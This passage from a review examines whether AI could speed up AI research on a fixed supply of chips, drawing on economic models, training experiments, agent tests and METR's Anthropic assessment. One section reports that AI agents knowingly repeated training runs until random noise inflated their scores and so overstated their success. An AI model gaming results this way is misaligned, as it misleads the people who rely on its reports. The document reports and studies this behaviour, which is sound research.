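If a company can extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this is a one-time gain that doesn't change whether progress explodes. To keep escaping the limit on compute, AI researchers would have to learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the full size. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether they can. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases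 and might get better at it, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models.

### The argument from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ for AI, so they used one from manufacturing. In 2014, economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated that σ between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, is about 0.7 in US factories. Epoch AI argued that if AI research is similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing economies, cites a later US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 by the same economists, but notes that it applies to traditional capital, not AI.

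*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson's reply to Epoch AI, first works out what different values of σ would mean. If σ is below 1, research with a fixed supply of chips has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. The middle column of the table gives this maximum as a multiple of today's speed, using Davidson's assumption that labour and compute start with equal weights. The last column puts two-thirds of the weight on compute instead.

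| σ | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, two-thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

If σ had the value estimated from manufacturing, unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible and doubts any limit below thirty. Such researchers could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early, work at smaller scales and optimise every piece of software, while workers in a washing machine factory have few comparable options. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is mainly a judgement about what brilliant researchers could do, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. It also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. With two-thirds of the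 weight on compute, a maximum speed of thirty times today's would require a σ of about 0.89 instead of 0.83.

Davidson also argues that estimates of σ usually describe short-term effects. Over longer periods they tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise production to use whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

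He also suggests, as a toy example, that AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's calculations in their heads, so labour could replace compute completely. Doing this would not help if the number of chips were fixed, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment itself.

Davidson has a stronger argument about frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This counts against a σ near zero when the compute input is measured in frontier experiments. But total compute grew enormously over the same period, so the data don't show what would happen to progress if compute stopped growing.

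Davidson notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over changes that large. This weakens Epoch AI's case, but the same objection applies equally to the assumption that σ is 1 and to Davidson's own range for σ.

Small differences in σ also have large effects when labour increases this much. With equal weights and 1,000 times as much labour, research goes about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 20 and 316. Davidson therefore expects compute to matter little early in an explosion but perhaps a great deal later. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in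 less than a year. Forethought gave about a 50% chance to simple acceleration, which would be far less extreme.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of existing data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to see how much of past progress came from data.
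- Give researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and compare how many useful improvements they find.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The random budgets would show how much progress depends on compute without relying on companies' spending choices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers too. Because this is expensive, they propose using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

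Doubling an input would reveal its weight but little about σ. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 26% when σ is 1 and by 23% when σ is 0.7, a difference too small for a survey of managers to detect. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 4.6 times as fast when σ is 1 and 2.2 times as fast when σ is 0.7. No company can hire 100 times as many people to test this, but it can run 100 times as many agents on the same problem while keeping the budget for experiments fixed.

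Testing whether small experiments predict large ones is more expensive. Finding out whether a method still works at the frontier requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

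## Training experiments: how far better algorithms depend on more chips

Researchers who can't afford frontier-scale runs can train small models of several sizes with an old and a new method, and see whether the new method's advantage grows with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for the main advances in language models between 2012 and 2023. An earlier comparison of 231 models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient over that period, and Gundlach's team wanted to find out where such a large gain came from.

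### The compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume this factor is the same for training runs of every size.

Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) units of compute to match the performance of a model trained with C units under the old method. If f(C) is constant, the improvement helps small and large runs equally. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the measured gain grows whenever companies buy more chips, even without new algorithms.

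### Replacing one part at a time

The first experiments used a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The researchers replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

| Newer part | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each processing step, not after it | 1.87 |
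| A better rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A better way to represent word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A better activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | below 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Four changes should together have produced a gain of 3.55 times, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the gain was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. In the same way, reversing a single change exaggerates how much that change contributed.

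The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the Transformer. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate estimates. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

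### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

The missing gains could come from improvements that matter more in larger runs. To test this, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and measured their *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss always remains because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers set this minimum at 1.9 and found that the rest falls as a power of training compute:

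loss above the minimum = k / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. At these values, halving the gap between the loss and its minimum takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows as researchers aim for better performance. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of 77.

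Transformers with the older parts had an α of 0.089, close to the modern value. Even over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the difference between the two values would add a factor of only about 1.6, so the many small improvements since 2017 hardly depend on scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how companies divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With 100 times as much compute, their formula makes the model about 29 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, the researchers behind a model named Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Switching to the Chinchilla formula makes little difference in small training runs but improves results more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated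 this gain from published formulas instead of training models, and they don't know how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

### Adding up the gains

The researchers then estimated what each change was worth at the compute of a notable training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer (with Kaplan's recipe) | 352 |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
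| All other changes, mainly mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct, or 88%. That gain leaves out better data and is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, so the 88% is not a share of all progress.

It also depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The 2023 training runs used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 calculations. An ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The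 scale-dependent share was close to 90% in both versions, so it is more reliable than the total.

The comparison might be unfair to LSTMs because researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. But the study may underestimate scale dependence by assuming a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that this gain grows with compute and predicted that it can exceed sevenfold at 10^22 calculations.

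### Why the baseline matters

When improvements are scale-dependent, the measured speed of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same algorithm but more compute each time. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay constant relative to an ordinary Transformer. The table starts from an invented 100-fold advantage over the LSTM.

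| Compared with | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LSTM | 100 | 163 | 266 | 433 | 706 |
| An ordinary Transformer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The company has invented nothing since year 0, but the top row still looks like sustained exponential progress. The gains are real, since an LSTM would need 706 times as much compute to match the latest model, but they come from adding chips and would stop if the company stopped adding them.

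The choice of performance level can matter just as much. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks.

### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the results to isolate the effect of growing compute. With compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 calculations, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

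The latest version implies slower progress in both cases. At the compute used for notable models, efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, doubling about every 11 months. At 10^16 calculations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold in about a decade. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years, following Moore's law, would have improved about 32-fold in that time.

This affects estimates of *r*, the returns to research. Suppose research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as staff numbers at leading companies recently did. Then *r* would be about 1.4 if efficiency doubled every 7 months and about 0.7 if it doubled every 13 months. These figures are rough, but the bias that Chan and colleagues warned of is large enough to change whether an estimate of *r* falls above or below 1.

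### Would research stall without more chips?

The most direct interpretation is that better algorithms need more chips to produce their gains. If so, a chip shortage would also make good ideas harder to recognise, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. In a small experiment, an algorithm as important as the Transformer could look like a modest improvement, and some algorithms might make small models worse but large ones better. AI researchers could therefore test thousands of ideas in small runs and still discard the best one.

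Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. In that case, AI systems might still improve themselves rapidly on fixed compute by searching for methods suited to small runs.

Forethought also considers the possibility that each increase in compute makes new improvements available. Researchers gradually exhaust the improvements at one scale, and more chips then let them find those at the next. If the number of chips stopped growing, progress would depend on how many improvements remained at the current scale, which we can't infer from past progress at smaller scales. Researchers trying to accelerate software progress with training runs of 10^32 calculations might find many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could make a software explosion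 either less or more likely.

The experiments can't show which of these explanations is right, because they compare only algorithms that people found while compute was growing. Two large changes in about a decade are also too few to predict when the next will come. If compute keeps growing, progress can stay roughly exponential under any of the explanations, as in the growth formula with a rising chip supply. The explanations lead to different predictions only if the chip supply stops growing.

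### Estimates of yearly progress

Most estimates from published models are higher than the 2.1-fold a year that the training experiments imply, and they cover different things. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and added his own best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | pretraining |
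| Whitfill and colleagues | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | all training |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A tenfold yearly gain means efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, compared with 7.6 months for a threefold gain.

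The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Ho and colleagues first had to estimate how much extra compute helps when the algorithm stays the same. They had enough data for only three families of models, all made by Meta. Two families implied a yearly gain of four- to fivefold, and the third implied 20-fold. They also assumed that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

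In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out another problem with comparing models that companies chose to train. How much compute a company uses may depend on how good its algorithms are. If the quality of the algorithms isn't measured, a statistical model may attribute some of their effect to compute, or some of compute's effect to them. According to Ho, correcting for this could cut the growth rate in his own earlier work to as little as one-ninth of its original value.

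The highest estimates measure how fast developers catch up with existing abilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Its 60-fold figure is a weighted average across scores, and the median is 16-fold. A developer can often catch up by *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so these savings don't show how quickly software could advance the frontier on fixed chips.

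If progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold, estimates of *r* based on the lower figure roughly double. Scale dependence then lowers them by an unknown amount. After considering both effects, Ho thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

### How much of the progress is better data

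Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to account for a gain that large.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that the gains come mostly from changes in training data. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger dataset with many artificial exercises in mathematics, coding and other skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, and he suspects it would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. He says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence.

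Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the kind of experiment that Ho and Whitfill proposed. They combined a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 calculations per run, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years (1.57 times per year), much less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

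This supports Millidge for small models, but data may matter less at the frontier because large models have much more capacity to spare for poor text. Many improvements to model design also show little benefit in small experiments because they are meant to keep very large training runs stable. The results also depend on the benchmarks, since coding tests would favor different training text.

Data has a smaller estimated share in one well-known case. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent program, nanochat, can train a model that matches it on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes the 600-fold saving to roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using chips more fully and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses, but they show how a fall in cost can overstate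 progress in algorithms.

Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, although training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Progress from better data might therefore continue with a fixed number of chips, but perhaps not for long. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same stock of web pages, and their study leaves open whether AI-written data can replace that stock. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow an acceleration but not stop it.

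### What nobody has measured about reinforcement learning

None of these training experiments covers reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has produced many recent gains. Ho cites an estimate that this approach improved the first reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Those models also cost more to run.

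Forethought expects these gains to depend on scale, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a large one once in ten. In 1,000 attempts, the small model will almost certainly have no success to learn from, while the large one will have about 100. But nobody has published a general formula for how the gain grows with compute. The gain is hard to isolate because reinforcement learning comes last in training and depends on all the earlier stages. Much of its value may also come from helping models with unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

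*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning methods plateau at different levels of performance, and that some methods that do best with little compute fall behind with more. But the researchers could use the early stages of a run that took 100,000 hours of chip time to predict its result. If this works generally, AI researchers could reject weak methods without completing full runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how pretraining compute affects later learning, but notes that researchers still disagree about what reinforcement learning changes in a model.

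Some of the early gains may also have come from moving compute between training stages. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. From that starting point, a company could expand reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. If outsiders count only pretraining compute, the resulting improvement looks like a better algorithm, but a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep repeating it.

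## Controlled tests: AI agents doing AI research

Whether the software loop can sustain itself depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how much progress it gets from each unit of compute, and how good its ideas are. In 2026 several groups measured some of these factors by giving AI agents research problems and comparing their results with human work.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

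Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 110 days. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated doubling times of about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon's growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold a year over the longer record to about tenfold. But companies were also adding chips and staff, so this acceleration doesn't show how much AI could improve itself on a fixed number of chips.

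The time horizon corresponds more closely to the share of tasks AI can do than to any other quantity in the theoretical models, and Tadepalli uses it that way. It describes how much human work a task contains. One of its developers, writing for METR (2026), cautions that it isn't the length of time an AI system can work independently.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be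 wrong too, and the public data can't rule this out.

METR also tried tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a long horizon on checkable tasks is not a direct measure of the share of all research that AI can automate. Epoch AI has tried to estimate that share by rating over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates them. The ratings cover the whole workflow, but they are Epoch AI's own judgements.

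### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of the whole research process, from finding an idea to testing it and recognising whether it worked. Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

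On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both AI models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. People therefore had to check everything. In the models of partial automation, human tasks like this limit progress.

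Two newer models didn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Evidently, both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one were difficult.

This was a hard standard, because the human method was a published success, and most human ideas fail. Owen and Bye don't report how a human team would have done with the same 3,000 hours. The test also covers only one invention.

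In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no single score to maximise. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both results. The graders knew the questions unusually well, though they may have favoured their own approach.

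Anthropic tested how well Claude Fable 5 judges research ideas, without asking it to carry them out. AI safety researchers chose between pairs of research proposals written by an AI model. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

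### Choosing experiments

AI does better when people supply the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments and interpret the results, using eight new, open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model planned the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip.

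Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and each model's score compares it with the best human attempt. A model scores 2 if it matches that attempt's result with half the experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

If experimental compute is the scarce input, this skill is worth more than extra researchers. In the formula that gives experiments a weight *a* in research effort, making each experiment 2.3 times as useful multiplies research effort by 2.3^*a*, or about 1.7 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds. If labour can't replace experiments at all, research effort rises by the full factor of 2.3.

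Better choices could also strengthen the software loop. The formula assumed that better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce but don't make experiments more useful. Suppose instead that the usefulness of experiments doubles τ (tau) times whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles. Progress on a fixed number of chips then accelerates if:

*r*(1 − *a* + *a*τ) > 1

With *r* at 1.2 and *a* at two-thirds, τ must be above 0.75. With *r* at 1.9, the highest central estimate from paper counts, τ needs to be only about 0.3.

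Nobody has measured τ. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' score has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but those models were also trained with more compute. The acceleration also depends on the measure, since performance measured by the final result of each attempt doubles every 14.6 months with no change in trend. The two measures could differ this way if results level off late in an attempt, because a small improvement in the final result would then correspond to a large saving in compute. The newest models may reach good results much faster than earlier models did, but not find much better ones.

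### The apple-picking model

Agents could beat experts in a short search and still fail at a longer one. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with their apple-picking robot, which reaches only the low branches. If agents can reach a share *h* of the possible improvements, the share still on the tree is:

remaining = *h* · e^(−*s*_H·*x*_H − *s*_A·*x*_A) + (1−*h*) · e^(−*s*_H·*x*_H)

Here *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *s*_H and *s*_A are how quickly each finds apples per unit of spending. People search the whole tree, so spending on them appears in both terms, while spending on agents reduces only the first.

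Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do (*s*_A = 1 and *s*_H = 0.1). The table compares spending everything on people with spending everything on agents.

| Units spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 35% |
| 5 | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 86% | 40% |

Agents are ahead up to about 5 units, but doubling their budget from 5 to 10 yields almost no more improvements. In this example, a company should switch to people well before 5 units, after about 1.8, when another unit spent on either would find the same number of improvements. From then on, people work through the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as before, so the agents produce a single jump but don't change the growth rate of human progress.

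In the standard equation, more AI labour always speeds up research, but in the apple-picking model the next jump requires a taller robot, meaning more capable agents. In a second version of the model, each generation's reach depends on the improvements found so far, so the agents can extend their own reach. Progress sustains itself without people only if enough undiscovered improvements lie just above the agents' current reach. Each doubling of the agents' time horizon must improve their research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

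### Do the optimization results fit?

METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR wanted to find the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement, and below which the agent would achieve more.

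METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge how much work each record took. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend on running the model and its experiments.

| Model | Improvement after re-testing | Expenditure horizon |
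|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of labour would have produced a gain of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes worked only for this exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

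These results fit the apple-picking model in two respects. Agents fell behind people at larger budgets, and newer models reached improvements that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could not. The model also predicts bigger gains on algorithms that no agent has worked on. Cunningham and Shetty cite a March 2026 example in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already tuned by hand. The agent kept about 20 changes, which together cut training time by about 11%. The NanoGPT record, by contrast, already included at least one improvement made by AI.

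The ceiling is less certain, because the agents may have still been improving slowly. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain well into the thousands of dollars. In the apple-picking model, the gain from another doubling eventually falls almost to zero. The horizons also depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is only $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the thinking and published research behind each record.

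The agents were wasteful with experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution. The two contributors, who had 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total, and one said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Opus 5.5, the model that beat the experts at choosing experiments, is newer than the models in this test and might do better.

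As human contributors cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same. In Jones's equation, this means that β is close to zero, so ideas were hardly getting harder to find. One reason may be that contributors' improving tools and intuition offset the growing scarcity of ideas. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range of training times.

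NanoGPT is also unusually easy to do research on. A run takes less than two minutes and produces a clear score, so an agent can test hundreds of changes in a few days. An agent could not do this with a frontier model, where a training run takes months.

### Letting the improved model do the next round

In all these tests, the agent stays the same while it works on something else. Nobody used the agent's improvements to train a new model and then measured whether that model was a better researcher.

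*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) comes closer to testing repeated self-improvement. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, designed ways for several copies of itself to divide a task, judged the results and then trained on the records of its own work. The improved model then repeated the process. After two cycles, its performance per unit of text produced was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. This is a feedback loop, but two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would grow, stay constant or fade. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the model could invent a better way of training models.

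Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the wider literature and found that some systems get better at improving themselves in limited settings. Existing studies don't establish that such improvement reliably accelerates. A direct test would have to follow several generations of systems while holding compute and human help fixed. Retraining small models repeatedly takes little compute, but they are too weak to do much frontier research.

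## Records from AI companies: how much research has sped up

Controlled tests give agents small problems and fixed budgets, while company records cover the research that produces frontier models. However, the companies decide how much of that research outsiders may see. The most detailed outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

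### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the evidence, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

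Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate *r*, the returns to research. Publishing it might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

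### How fast the models improved

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. The trend includes unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to them.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
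| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as in the two years before. The 95% range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence.

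The data could show a steeper trend, a single jump or both. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise rose at the old rate, though one could argue this from the public models alone. A jump combined with a steeper trend is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.

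Reasoning models are a precedent for such a mixture. Epoch AI found that they brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, which could explain the change even if AI did none of the research. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, and one of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration.

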